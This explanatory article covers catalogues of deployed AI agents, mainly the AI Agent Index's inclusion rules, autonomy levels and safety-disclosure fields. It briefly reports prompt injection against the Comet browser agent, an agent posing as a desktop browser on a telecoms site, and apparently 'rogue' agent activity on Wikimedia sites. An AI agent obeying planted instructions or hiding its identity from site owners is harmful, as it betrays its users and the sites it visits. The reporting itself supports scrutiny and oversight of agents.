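# Catalogues of deployed AI agents and their documented safety features

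## What is a catalogue of AI agents for?

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, with limited human involvement. While a chatbot answers a question about flights with text, an agent can open the airline's site, fill in the passenger form and pay. Agents have multiplied quickly. Of the 30 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), 24 were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. A catalogue of AI agents is a systematic record of these products. Some catalogues give little more than a name and a short description. The AI Agent Index, which academic researchers compile mainly from public documents, also covers how each agent works, which company is responsible for it and what that company has published about safety. The earlier, 2024 edition describes 67 systems.

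Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, is an example of why people want such a record. Perplexity, an American company, released it in July 2025 and advertises it for chores such as sorting an inbox, ordering groceries and planning a holiday.

A buyer at another firm who wants to know whether staff can safely let Comet into their work accounts would start with Perplexity's own security pages. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, which draws on the company's public material, lists SOC 2 and PCI (standards for protecting customer data and card payments) and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. All three concern how data is handled, but the buyer needs to know what the agent does once it is inside an account. The entry's fields on that subject, which cover internal safety results, outside testing and containment, are all marked "None found", meaning that the Index's researchers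 found no public information. The Index uses "None" for a confirmed absence.

A regulator wants to know who is responsible for the product and which model it runs on. Company records show that the legal entity is Perplexity AI, Inc., incorporated in Delaware. The Index entry lists the underlying model only as "unsure", so a regulator would have to ask Perplexity.

A website owner may want to know whether a visitor is Comet. Owners usually check the user-agent string, a line in each request in which the visiting program names itself, against a commercial directory of such names. One such directory, Known Agents, lists six products as AI agents, but not Comet. Its entry for Perplexity's search crawler, *What is PerplexityBot?*, gives a sample string and a method of verification, but the crawler is a different program. *Perplexity Comet*, a page from the security vendor HUMAN Security, describes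 strings like those of an ordinary Chromium browser, plus some headers specific to Perplexity. The Index's researchers found no string published by Perplexity itself, and cite outside accounts in which Comet's string is the same as Chrome's. These two descriptions do not quite match, so an owner would have to check the server logs.

Even a published name is weak evidence of who is visiting a site. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (2026) reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, found 824 IP addresses searching for passwords and access keys under the names of four AI companies' crawlers. None were within the address ranges that those companies publish. Genuine agents can also pass as ordinary browsers. In Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026), the security vendor Cequence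 describes a consumer agent that signed in to a telecoms carrier's site and reviewed bills while presenting itself as a desktop browser. The agent was exposed by how quickly its traffic switched to a new browser version, going from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours when the carrier's customers took about two weeks to switch.

Agents that are hard to identify create work for the owners of the sites they use. *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes an investigation by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, into activity on its own sites. The foundation found test edits, failed attempts to misuse a public note-taking tool and millions of automated requests, all from agents that it believes OpenAI operates. It complained about the effort needed to trace the activity to an operator, and asked AI companies to run their systems in a way that site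 owners can easily identify.

### The parts of an agent

The base model is the language model that an agent runs on. Scaffolding is all the software that a developer puts around the model to give it tools, memory and a loop in which to plan and act. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the 2024 edition, describes present-day agents as compound systems of this sort.

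The scaffolding sends the model the user's goal, the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, which may contain a request to use one of those tools, such as "open this page" or "send this form". The scaffolding checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text it sends the model next. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or some limit stops the run. Memory is whatever the scaffolding stores outside the model and feeds back in later, such as notes on the current task or facts about the user from last month. Permissions determine which accounts, files and payment methods the agent can reach, and which steps a person has to approve.

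An AI agent's tools determine how much harm its mistakes can do. For example, a model that can only look up customer records could delete them if given a different tool. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracks 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software, over the 16 months to February 2026. In that time, the share of downloads that went to tools for changing things, rather than only reading them, rose from 27% to 65%, though downloads are an imperfect measure of use.

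A typical safety test of a base model consists of asking it questions and scoring the replies. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes four ways an agent's situation differs from that test: its inputs, its outputs, its interactions with an environment, and the internal processing that the scaffolding imposes. The inputs matter most in Comet's case, because a model inside a browser receives the full text of pages written by strangers rather than one question from one person. That text may include a prompt injection, an instruction planted in the content for the agent to follow against its user's wishes. Researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, found that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection. Comet also drew scrutiny over a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's own computer. Testing the model alone could not have found this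 second weakness, because it was in the product around the model.

The experimental evidence is newer and less complete. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares base models with the scientific agents built on them and finds that safety behaviour can change even when the model's weights, its learned parameters, stay the same. The agents were not uniformly worse at answering scientific questions, so a general weakening of the model does not explain the changes. The researchers do not yet know which parts of the scaffolding are responsible, or how far the result extends beyond scientific agents. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests six models on largely the same items, both directly and through three scaffolds. Each scaffold has its own internal prompts, so any difference in results can be attributed only to the scaffold as a whole.

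Scaffolding can also make a system safer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who ran an automated search over designs in which several agents work together and reported a 79.4% improvement in safety. A good result for the base model is therefore only a reasonable starting point. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* recommends testing the assembled agent, and testing it again whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the logic that coordinates them changes. Commercial products change in these ways all the time, often without notice to the customer, so a test from last year may no longer apply.

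### Who controls which part

One company may make the base model, another (the developer) may build the agent product, and a third (the deployer) may put that product to use. In one case that Staufer and colleagues describe, OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffolding of ChatGPT Agent, runs the agent on a virtual computer it hosts, and can see much of the setting in which people use it. If a test of the whole agent finds a fault, OpenAI can fix it at the level where it arose.

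HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, is in a different position with its Breeze agents. OpenAI supplies the models, and HubSpot builds the templates, the connections to customer data and the orchestration, which is the layer that decides what runs when. The business that buys Breeze then fills in the templates, chooses the events that trigger an agent and decides whether a person must approve its actions, so HubSpot cannot foresee every use. Approval is on by default, but automatically triggered agents can work in the background without it. If an agent sends a wrong offer to every client on a list, the cause may lie in the model, in HubSpot's template or in the customer's own wording. None of the three companies can see all three layers, and the customer, for example, cannot inspect the model.

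Comet falls between these two because Perplexity has direct access to the browser the agent runs in. No company in any of these arrangements has much control over outside tools and websites.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that regulators and buyers risk false assurance if they rely on documents about the base model alone. This seems right for a product like Breeze, where a model maker's safety report cannot cover templates the model maker never saw. When one company owns every layer, a proper test is possible, but there is no guarantee that anyone will carry it out or publish the result. Staufer and colleagues also point out that the split helps evaluators, because almost all the agents in the 2025 edition depend on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Evaluators who study a handful of models therefore learn something about most of the market.

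### Five kinds of record

Several kinds of lists now cover AI systems, and people easily confuse them. They differ in what each entry represents and who supplies the information.

| Kind of record | What one entry describes | Who supplies the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Research index | One product or system | Outside researchers, from public documents, with corrections from developers |
| Developer score | One company, rated against set criteria | Scorers, from what the company publishes or tells them |
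| Government register | One system in official use or under a legal duty | The body that uses or sells the system |
| Incident database | One event | Journalists, investigators, volunteers and affected parties |
| Commercial directory | One product or bot on offer or in circulation | Vendors' own material and the directory's staff |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known developer score, rates companies on how much they disclose. Its rating of OpenAI gives some indication of the company's general disclosure practices but doesn't distinguish between the five OpenAI products that have their own entries in the 2025 AI Agent Index. Government registers are backed by law or official policy and cover only what that law or policy names.

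An incident database starts from harm or odd behaviour and works back towards a product, which is not always identified. For example, the research organisation Transluce publishes cases of agent activity on the public internet in its series *Incident Investigations*. An October 2026 entry on unexplained searches of historical newspapers is labelled "Model and operator unknown."

Commercial directories are far larger than anything researchers have compiled by hand. AIAgentsList.com listed over 600 products when Staufer and colleagues consulted it, twenty times the number in their own edition. The marketplaces where people obtain agents are larger still. *AgentSearchBench* (2026), a test of how well search tools find suitable agents, collected nearly 10,000 from the GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and a third platform, and noted that their documentation was inconsistent. Buyers can learn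 from a directory that a product exists, but the facts in its entry often come from the seller. Known Agents, for example, openly invites operators to suggest updates to their entries.

### The AI Agent Index and its purposes

The first edition appeared in February 2025 and described the field as of 31 December 2024. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Harvard and other universities wrote it, and Casper and colleagues called it the first public database about deployed agentic systems. Iyer (2025), in *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*, wrote that his outlet, Tech Policy Press, knew of no equivalent framework for agents at the time. The claim to be first holds only in a narrow sense, because lists of agents already existed and the researchers used some of them, including AIAgentsList.com, to find candidates. The new feature was a fixed set of questions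 about each system, including questions about safety.

The second edition followed in February 2026 with a new lead author, Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge, and describes products as of 31 December 2025. The university announced it on 20 February in *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Staufer and colleagues published the peer-reviewed paper in June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, in Montreal. They narrowed the inclusion rules and examined each product in more depth. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only nine fields carried over unaltered from the year before, so readers can learn little about whether the industry improved by comparing the two editions' totals.

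The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index seems to be the latest, as its home page was headed "Updated 2025 Edition" in June 2026. The index has no close rival. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, compares agents' performance on nine benchmarks. *AgentPulse* (2026) is more similar to the index. Its registry scans a model marketplace and popular code repositories for new agents every six hours, and people check details such as the provider's name. To be included, an agent must show at least one of 18 observable signals, such as benchmark results, software packages or mentions on social platforms. The registry therefore notices new products much sooner than a yearly index, but these signals reveal little about safeguards.

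Both editions of the Index address nearly the same questions: who develops agents, where people use them, what goes into building them, how developers evaluate them and what guardrails they have. The intended readers changed somewhat. In 2025 Casper and colleagues said the Index would help users understand what an agent can and cannot do, show developers other systems on the market in detail, help auditors decide what to examine, and give policymakers evidence to base rules on. They also hoped to improve public understanding. The benefit to auditors is easy to believe. Someone about to test Comet can use its entry to decide where to begin, because it shows that Perplexity's published safety work concerns prompt injection and that the researchers found nothing on containment.

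A year later, Staufer and colleagues addressed policymakers more firmly, suggesting that voluntary reporting falls short and that structured requirements may be necessary. Developers can use the 2025 edition as a list of missing documents, and researchers can use it as a baseline for measuring later disclosure. Neither paper lists website owners among its intended readers, although the 2025 edition has a field for how each agent identifies itself to the sites it visits. An annual catalogue would be of little use to website owners day to day, because agent traffic can change within weeks. The disguised agent at the telecoms carrier went from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000 within three weeks of its launch.

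## Which systems count as agents?

Researchers have never agreed on what an AI agent is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that senses its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A far narrower definition from 2023 requires that the system's actions consistently contribute to its goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium from September 2026, presents several competing scales of autonomy.

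A catalogue of AI agents needs a rule for which products to include. Both editions of the AI Agent Index list conditions that a product must meet, rather than defining "agent". According to the Index's FAQ on the 2024 edition, the conditions are meant to capture systems that could have significant impacts. A product that most people would call an agent can therefore fail to qualify.

### Agency as a matter of degree

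Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, supplied the starting point for both editions. They wanted to anticipate the harms of systems that were becoming more agentic, and they deliberately avoided a yes-or-no definition. They describe four properties, and the more of them a system has, especially in combination, the more agency it has:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how.
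- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed to achieve a particular, quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, pick out the relevant papers, read them, follow up the bibliographies and write the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. It would search the literature by itself, so the user would not need to say which papers were relevant, and might not be able to.

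Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, by which they mean the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but Chan and colleagues do not regard them as having agency because the robots do only what their designers intended, within the factory.

A scale works well for thinking about risk, but it is incomplete as a filter because it sets no cutoff for which systems count as agents.

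### The 2024 test

Casper and colleagues counted a system as an agent only if it had meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, judged on the four properties. They describe ChatGPT-4o as a product that lets users customise its standing instructions, holds open-ended conversations and can search the web when answering. Taskade, Talkdesk, Vonage's virtual assistant and IBM WatsonX were among the products that did not meet this standard.

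The comparison is easy to understand but hard to repeat. It has no score or count, so two careful people could disagree about a borderline product. Checking a decision later would also require access to ChatGPT as it was in 2024.

The comparison was one step in a decision graph that also filtered systems by type. The researchers excluded standalone language models, as well as frameworks for building agents unless the framework came with its own flagship agent. This rule excluded AutoGPT, Dust and Lindy. A system also needed a name, which ruled out simple agents built to demonstrate a benchmark. Finally, it had to handle diverse tasks in an open-ended way, so tools that only propose solutions to requests for code changes did not qualify.

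Under the remaining steps, a system had to be open source or deployed as a product by 31 December 2024, and an open-source system also had to be competitive when used off the shelf. ReAct, an early agent design from 2022, did not meet the off-the-shelf condition. Versions of the same named system shared one entry.

The last step in the graph gave the researchers discretion to include a system that did not strictly fit. They used this discretion only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet deployed externally, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Project Mariner.

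The index included o3 and Mariner, which were among the most discussed announcements of December 2024. Without them, it would have looked out of date on publication. But o3 is a reasoning model, and the index otherwise excluded models. The index also left out OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, because it was deployed after the cut-off, although Mariner had not been deployed by then either. Little-known startups that had announced products had no similar exception.

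### The 2025 test

Casper and colleagues suggested that later surveys could be limited to systems with more agency or more expected impact. Staufer and colleagues applied both limits. To assess agency, they relied heavily on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who rate a system on four dimensions instead of giving it a single score.

The first dimension, autonomy, runs from A.0 to A.5 and is adapted from engineers' levels for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so an agent with limited powers in the physical world gets the same rating, E.3, as one with moderate powers that can act only through people. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal to setting one's own goals without limit. Generality ranges from a single task to all human cognitive work.

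Their worked examples show why an inclusion test needs more than one of these dimensions. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, rates A.3 for autonomy because it plays without human guidance, but only E.1 for efficacy and G.1 for generality because it can do nothing outside the game. Waymo's driverless car rates A.4 for autonomy and E.4 for efficacy, yet it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both rate G.3 for generality, but Claude is one level higher on the other three dimensions.

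The full 2025 test has ten criteria in three groups:

| Group | Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: all four required | Autonomy | At least L2 on a five-level scale |
| | Goal complexity | At least three autonomous tool calls, made reliably, from a high-level instruction |
| | Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer, and the ability to choose tools |
| | Generality | Able to handle loosely specified instructions and adapt to new, related tasks |
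| Impact: any one required | Public interest | At least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars for an open-source project |
| | Market significance | A developer worth at least $1 billion |
| | Developer significance | A developer on at least one of four named lists |
| Practicality: all three required | Public availability | Open to the public, not internal or a limited pre-release |
| | Deployability | Usable with little configuration and no software engineering expertise |
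| | General purpose | Able to do general tasks in practice, however the developer advertises it |

GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and a star there is roughly a bookmark. The four lists are the companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored in 2024; the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body; the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in 2024; and the signatories of China's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments.

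Chan's four properties reappear under new names. Directness of impact is now the requirement for write access. Goal-directedness and long-term planning fall under goal complexity, and underspecification appears in the wording of both goal complexity and generality. Staufer and colleagues added the requirement for three tool calls because they needed a criterion that a person could check against a product's documentation.

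The 2025 edition also dropped the comparison with ChatGPT. Its test for write access does not depend on what competing products can do. The public availability rule excludes limited pre-releases, although the 2024 researchers had used their discretion to include similar systems. The team still used judgement on ambiguous products, which it researched in full before deciding whether to include them.

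### Five levels of autonomy

The L2 in the table comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement and names each level after the user's role. To show how the levels differ, the paper compares how an agent with the same model, tools and computer would handle the same request at each level. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

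- **L1, operator.** The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when asked and offers to complete lines of code.
- **L2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, and they divide the work. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent plans and works over long stretches, asking the user which topics to explore further. The user can comment, pause the work or request changes, but may have no way to take control directly.
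- **L4, approver.** The agent shows its plan without inviting comments. It contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential step.
- **L5, observer.** The user receives a finished report. Until then, the user can follow the activity logs, and the only control is an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue from this that autonomy is a design decision and does not simply follow from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each action, and a simple program that can only use a calculator may run unattended in the background all day. They say the second program has high autonomy but low agency because it has so few tools. This distinction helps explain why the 2025 test has separate criteria for autonomy and write access.

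*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's internally built agents by risk, adopts all five levels of the scale. It traces the general idea to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment.

Readers need to check which scale a level number belongs to. On an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents*, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. On Feng's scale, the user has these roles, and collaborator comes before consultant.

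Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, a standby user gives the kind of help that belongs to L4, then L3, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The amount of help needed determines the level. A poorly performing agent that cannot accept help would fail every round and never receive a level, even though it is an L5 agent by design. For the 2025 Index, Staufer and colleagues assigned levels from public information, including what they could see in the products' interfaces, without running such experiments.

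### How demanding is L2?

Staufer and colleagues' autonomy criterion says that an agent must operate with "minimal human oversight" and make consequential decisions without continuous user input. Their minimum level, L2, does not fit this description well. Feng and colleagues expect user and agent to communicate most often at L2, where the user sees all the agent's work and can step in at any moment. They class OpenAI's Operator as L2.

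The mismatch seems to come from combining two scales. The 2025 paper quotes its requirement from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level A.3, where the system does most tasks independently but relies on a person's input for critical determinations. Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as equivalent to L2, but it reads more like L3, where the agent takes the lead and consults its user. L2 is arguably closest to A.2, where the person must stay engaged and be ready to take control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, at A.2.

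Raising the autonomy threshold by one level would probably exclude few products in the Index, because most cover a range of levels and even the turn-based chat assistants reach L3 at the top of theirs. A chatbot at A.2 would fail anyway for lack of write access, so the autonomy criterion excludes fewer systems than being listed first suggests.

### Three borderline products

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, who use it in a terminal, a window for typing commands. It came out in February 2025, too late for the first edition. It passes the 2025 impact test on several measures, with a peak of 348,625 searches in a month, 50,700 GitHub stars, a developer valued at $183 billion and a place on three of the four lists. It can edit files and run commands, so it has write access.

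Claude Code's autonomy ranges from L1 to L4. In planning mode it is much like a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval on it can work through many steps without asking the user. L1 is below the threshold for inclusion, yet Claude Code is included, so the threshold must apply to a product's most autonomous mode.

Claude Code could have been excluded under the general-purpose criterion, because Anthropic advertises it as a coding agent. Staufer and colleagues include it because it can use code to do general tasks. For instance, a user could ask it to sort a folder of invoices by date, and it could write and run a short program to do so.

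GitHub Copilot is also an assistant for programmers. It easily meets the impact test because of the size of GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, but the researchers exclude it as a narrow, coding-only product. They include OpenAI's Codex. They give no detailed rule for distinguishing coding-only products from those that qualify, but a prompt they used to find candidates suggests two criteria. It specified coding agents that support the Model Context Protocol and can also take actions unrelated to coding. The distinction is fragile, because a developer could make an excluded product eligible with one update that connects it to more outside tools.

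The 2024 edition had no such boundary. It excluded tools that handled only one type of coding request, but accepted systems that specialised in software engineering more broadly. Of its 67 systems, 50 specialised in software engineering or computer use.

Casper and colleagues rejected "IBM WatsonX" in 2024 because it did not have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o. The 2025 edition includes a watsonx product, and the one on its list of candidates is watsonx Orchestrate. Staufer and colleagues do not specifically explain the change.

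Several things could explain why the researchers assessed watsonx differently in 2024 and 2025. They may have been looking at different products, since watsonx is a brand that covers several. The criteria had also changed from a comparison to a list of fixed requirements. The change in how they treated platforms for building agents may have mattered most. In 2024, they excluded frameworks without their own flagship agent. In 2025, a platform qualified if customers could set up agents on it without software engineering skills, and the researchers assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily create. On that basis, they found that agents deployed through watsonx could start work in response to an event and carry it out without a person's involvement. IBM may also have improved the product during the year.

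These explanations are compatible, and the published record does not show how much each contributed. Citing watsonx as an example of a product that became an agent in 2025 would be a mistake. The researchers rejected Dust, Gumloop and Lindy as frameworks in the 2024 edition but listed them among the 2025 candidates, so the change in how they treated platforms was not specific to IBM.

### What the impact criteria measure

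Two of the three impact criteria concern the developer, not the product. An agent that hardly anyone uses meets the impact requirement if the company releasing it is worth $1 billion. The same agent from a small company would need 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars.

Selecting by search volume alone would have filled the Index mostly with consumer products. Staufer and colleagues note that enterprise agents usually have lower search volumes, and office workers who use an agent inside their employer's software have little reason to search for it by name. Market value is a crude way to include business products. The researchers acknowledge that their criteria favour well-funded companies and established products, and may disadvantage new developers and regional innovations.

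The popularity figures also have problems. To estimate searches, the team used a language model to generate likely search terms for each product and then took commercial estimates for the top five. They had to avoid ambiguous terms such as "comet", which could also refer to astronomy. Searches for agents built into larger products are hard to estimate, because people may search for the larger product instead. The entries report monthly figures, but the written rule is unclear on whether the 10,000 searches are per month or per year, a twelvefold difference for a product with steady interest.

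GitHub stars show that programmers have noticed a project, not that they use it. A product with many stars may not be open source either. For example, Claude Code has a popular GitHub page, but the Index lists the product itself as closed.

User numbers would be a better measure of impact, but an index compiled from public documents can use them only where companies publish them. A rule that depended on them would reward companies for disclosing large numbers and let others stay out of the index by withholding theirs. The current criteria at least do not let a large developer avoid an entry this way.

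### Which agency criteria still separate products?

As of late 2026, requiring three autonomous tool calls excludes very little, though it may have been a reasonable way to tell agents from chatbots when the researchers chose it. An assistant that runs three web searches before answering a question about flights meets the requirement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel described Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, as able to carry out extended sequences of actions without direct supervision.

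Write access better separates such an assistant from an agent, because the assistant can only report what it finds. Staufer and colleagues similarly distinguish browser agents from the web search functions of ChatGPT and Claude, which mainly retrieve and summarise information. But write access is becoming common, and it doesn't show how much an agent can change. Permission to edit one document and permission to run any command on a computer both count as write access. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale would separate these cases, but the Index reduces the scale to a yes or no.

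A future edition could raise the minimum number of tool calls, although any minimum will become outdated. It could instead measure how long a task an agent can complete. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest something similar for goal complexity, measured by the effort a person would need for the same task. Measuring task length would require testing, which the Index does not do, or trustworthy test results from developers.

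### From 95 candidates to 30 entries

The 2025 team found 95 candidates by querying three AI research tools. They then compared the list with the 2024 edition and two other catalogues, and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. Selection by prominence started at this stage, because the team asked the tools for the "most significant" agents and, in one prompt, for agents that were widely used, came from notable companies or were much discussed. A useful but obscure agent could therefore be missing from the 95 as well as from the final 30. The published list of candidates shows which agents were included but doesn't explain why the others were left out.

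Staufer and colleagues defend the small number of agents as a choice of depth over breadth. They argue that the most widely deployed agents are likely to have the greatest effect, and that careful human research takes time. The 2025 edition has 45 fields for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 in total. Covering all 95 candidates would have required 4,275. The 2024 edition covered more systems but had only 33 fields for each. They accept that language models with search tools could make wider coverage possible, but say they prioritized high-quality human work.

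This is a good argument for having about 30 entries but a less convincing one for choosing these 30, because the impact criteria do not establish which agents people use most. The researchers could have ranked the candidates by use and covered the top 30 in the same depth.

The Index counts a company's ready-made agents and its tools for building agents as one entry if they serve similar purposes, but it lists products for different audiences separately. OpenAI has five entries, a sixth of those behind every Index-wide percentage, and counting by developer would give different results.

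### Which findings depend on the cut-off?

The findings on openness are the most sensitive to how agents are selected. In the 2024 edition, developers had released the code for 33 of 67 systems, including 16 of the 18 academic projects. The 2025 criteria favour finished products from large companies, and 23 of the 30 agents are fully closed. The change in selection could explain much of the difference, so the difference is not good evidence that developers became more secretive within a year.

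The share of systems with a documented safety policy changed in the opposite direction. Casper and colleagues found a formal policy for 13 of 67 systems, and Staufer and colleagues found references to a safety framework for 15 of 30. The two editions define this field differently, but the share would probably have risen even with identical definitions, because large AI companies are the most likely to publish such documents and their products make up a larger share of the second edition.

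The 2025 edition may make the industry look more open about safety than it is. Well-resourced companies leave most safety fields empty, and the small commercial developers left out of the edition probably publish even less. However, the excluded products also include agents for areas such as law, and their customers may demand documents that buyers of general-purpose agents do not.

The share of safety fields with no public information also depends partly on how many enterprise products the researchers included. In the 2025 edition, the share is 56% (135 of 240 fields). The 13 enterprise products have the largest gaps, and without them it would be 49% (66 of 136), though the broad conclusion would still hold. A selection based on search volume alone would be most likely to leave out these products.

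The dominance of American developers looks more robust. They account for 45 of the 67 systems in the 2024 edition (67%) and 21 of the 30 in the 2025 edition (70%), despite the very different inclusion tests. However, both editions relied mainly on English sources, which could have raised both percentages, though the second also used Mandarin sources.

The finding that almost all the 2025 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models is harder to judge, because the way agents were selected may have affected it. Large business platforms have commercial reasons to offer the best-known models. Small open-source projects may have more reason to use models that anyone can download and run, but few such projects could meet the impact criteria without 20,000 stars.

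## How is an entry researched and checked?

Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates, including Claude Code, for the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index. Seven authors researched the products that remained after screening, and nobody tested an agent at any stage. At least one other author reviewed each field, a language model searched for errors, and the developers had four weeks to ask for corrections.

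### Dividing the work by field

Each of the seven authors filled in certain groups of fields for all the agents. This helps most with fields that need interpretation. An author who decides what counts as a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what software can reach, can apply the same rule to every product. If each author had written four or five whole entries instead, an apparent difference between two products might only reflect how their authors interpreted a field. But every entry now has several authors, so a contradiction between two of its fields is easier to miss.

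| Group | Fields | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion criteria | 4 | Search volume, GitHub stars, the developer's market value and its presence on the lists of important developers |
| Product overview | 8 | Name, description, release date, advertised use, price, customers, website and category |
| Company and accountability | 8 | Developer, legal entity, place of incorporation, profit status, parent company, terms and policies, safety framework and compliance with standards |
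| Technical capabilities | 8 | Base model, documentation, what the agent can observe, what it can do, memory, interface, user roles and open or closed components |
| Autonomy and control | 5 | Autonomy level, approval rules, visibility of the agent's actions, stop controls and usage statistics |
| Ecosystem interaction | 4 | Identification to people, identification to websites, connection standards and conduct on the web |
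| Safety, evaluation and impact | 8 | Guardrails, containment, risks evaluated, internal results, outside testing, benchmark results, rewards for reporting bugs and known incidents |

Staufer and colleagues describe 45 fields in six categories and mention the inclusion criteria separately, but their published list has 45 fields only if the four inclusion criteria are counted. That leaves 41 fields in the descriptive part of an entry.

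The authors worked from a written guide, which they revised after trial rounds. Every field needed a source, with a link to the exact passage or a time stamp for a video. Accepted sources included official documentation, company blogs, help pages, conference demos and trust centres, which are pages where companies post security certificates and test reports. Where possible, the authors also opened accounts and looked at the products' interfaces. They were to record concrete findings rather than interpretations, and to describe the agent rather than its base model. Completed fields average 14 words.

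### The Claude Code entry

Staufer and colleagues print the Claude Code entry as their sample because the product is so well documented. Unusually, the entry has no field marked "None" or "None found". Across the edition, the researchers found no information for 227 of 1,350 fields.

Most of the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry comes from Anthropic's own documents. It copies the company's product description word for word, names the legal entity as Anthropic, PBC, incorporated in Delaware, and lists the security standards that Anthropic claims to meet. Its information about permissions also comes from company documentation. Claude Code can only read files by default, needs the user's approval to edit them or run commands, and can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. Readers can check these facts against the linked pages, which the Index archives in case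 the originals change, but this only confirms what Anthropic has written about its own product.

Other fields depend on the researchers' judgement. Anthropic documents the planning and automatic approval modes, but the researchers assigned the autonomy rating of L1 to L4 themselves. For the field on whether the agent identifies itself to people as an AI, they rely on Anthropic's usage policy, which forbids customers to use Claude to convince someone that they are talking to a human. They read this as "implying" that products built on Claude must not hide that they are AI. That is a fair reading, but the policy governs customers rather than the software, and the field contains no evidence of what Claude Code discloses by default.

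The safety fields involve a less obvious judgement about whether tests of a base model count as tests of the agent. For Claude Code, the entries for risks evaluated, internal results and outside testing all cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the base models it can use. A system card is a developer's report on an AI system's tests, risks and safeguards. Under the guide, tests of a base model alone do not count unless the annotator puts them properly in context. The researchers evidently accepted the card's section on agentic misuse and its results on a tool-use benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. A stricter reader could have left those fields empty. Staufer and colleagues seem to have used both standards. They credit Claude Code with information in all eight safety fields, including outside testing, but they list only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex as agents with documented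 third-party testing.

Entries draw least on outside reports, but these matter in the field on web conduct. Anthropic says that its web programs obey robots.txt, a file where site owners state what automated visitors should leave alone, and do not try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out. The researchers added accounts from journalists and site operators, who described periods of very heavy crawling and some cases where the programs appeared to ignore owners' preferences until new rules took effect. All of this concerns three programs called ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot. A site owner cannot tell from the entry which of these names, if any, Claude Code uses.

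### "None found", "None" and "Not applicable"

In the field for outside testing, "None" would confirm that no outside body had tested the agent. "None found" means that researchers found no such test, though one may exist in a document that the developer shows only to paying customers or keeps private. "Not applicable" means that the question does not arise, as in the parent company field of the Claude Code entry, since Anthropic has no parent company.

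A reader who confuses the first two markers may accuse a developer of lacking a safety feature when researchers only failed to find documentation of one. Comet's containment field, for example, is marked "None found". A journalist who took this to mean that Comet has no containment would be going beyond the evidence, and so would a buyer who assumed that Perplexity has some but hadn't mentioned it.

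"None found" has a slightly stronger meaning in the annotators' guide than in the published definition. Annotators were to use it when they were confident the information did not exist, and to write "UNSURE" when it might exist somewhere. A published "None found" should therefore follow a serious search, at least of documents in English and Mandarin. But the guide's list of markers omits "None", so the annotators may not have recorded confirmed absences consistently.

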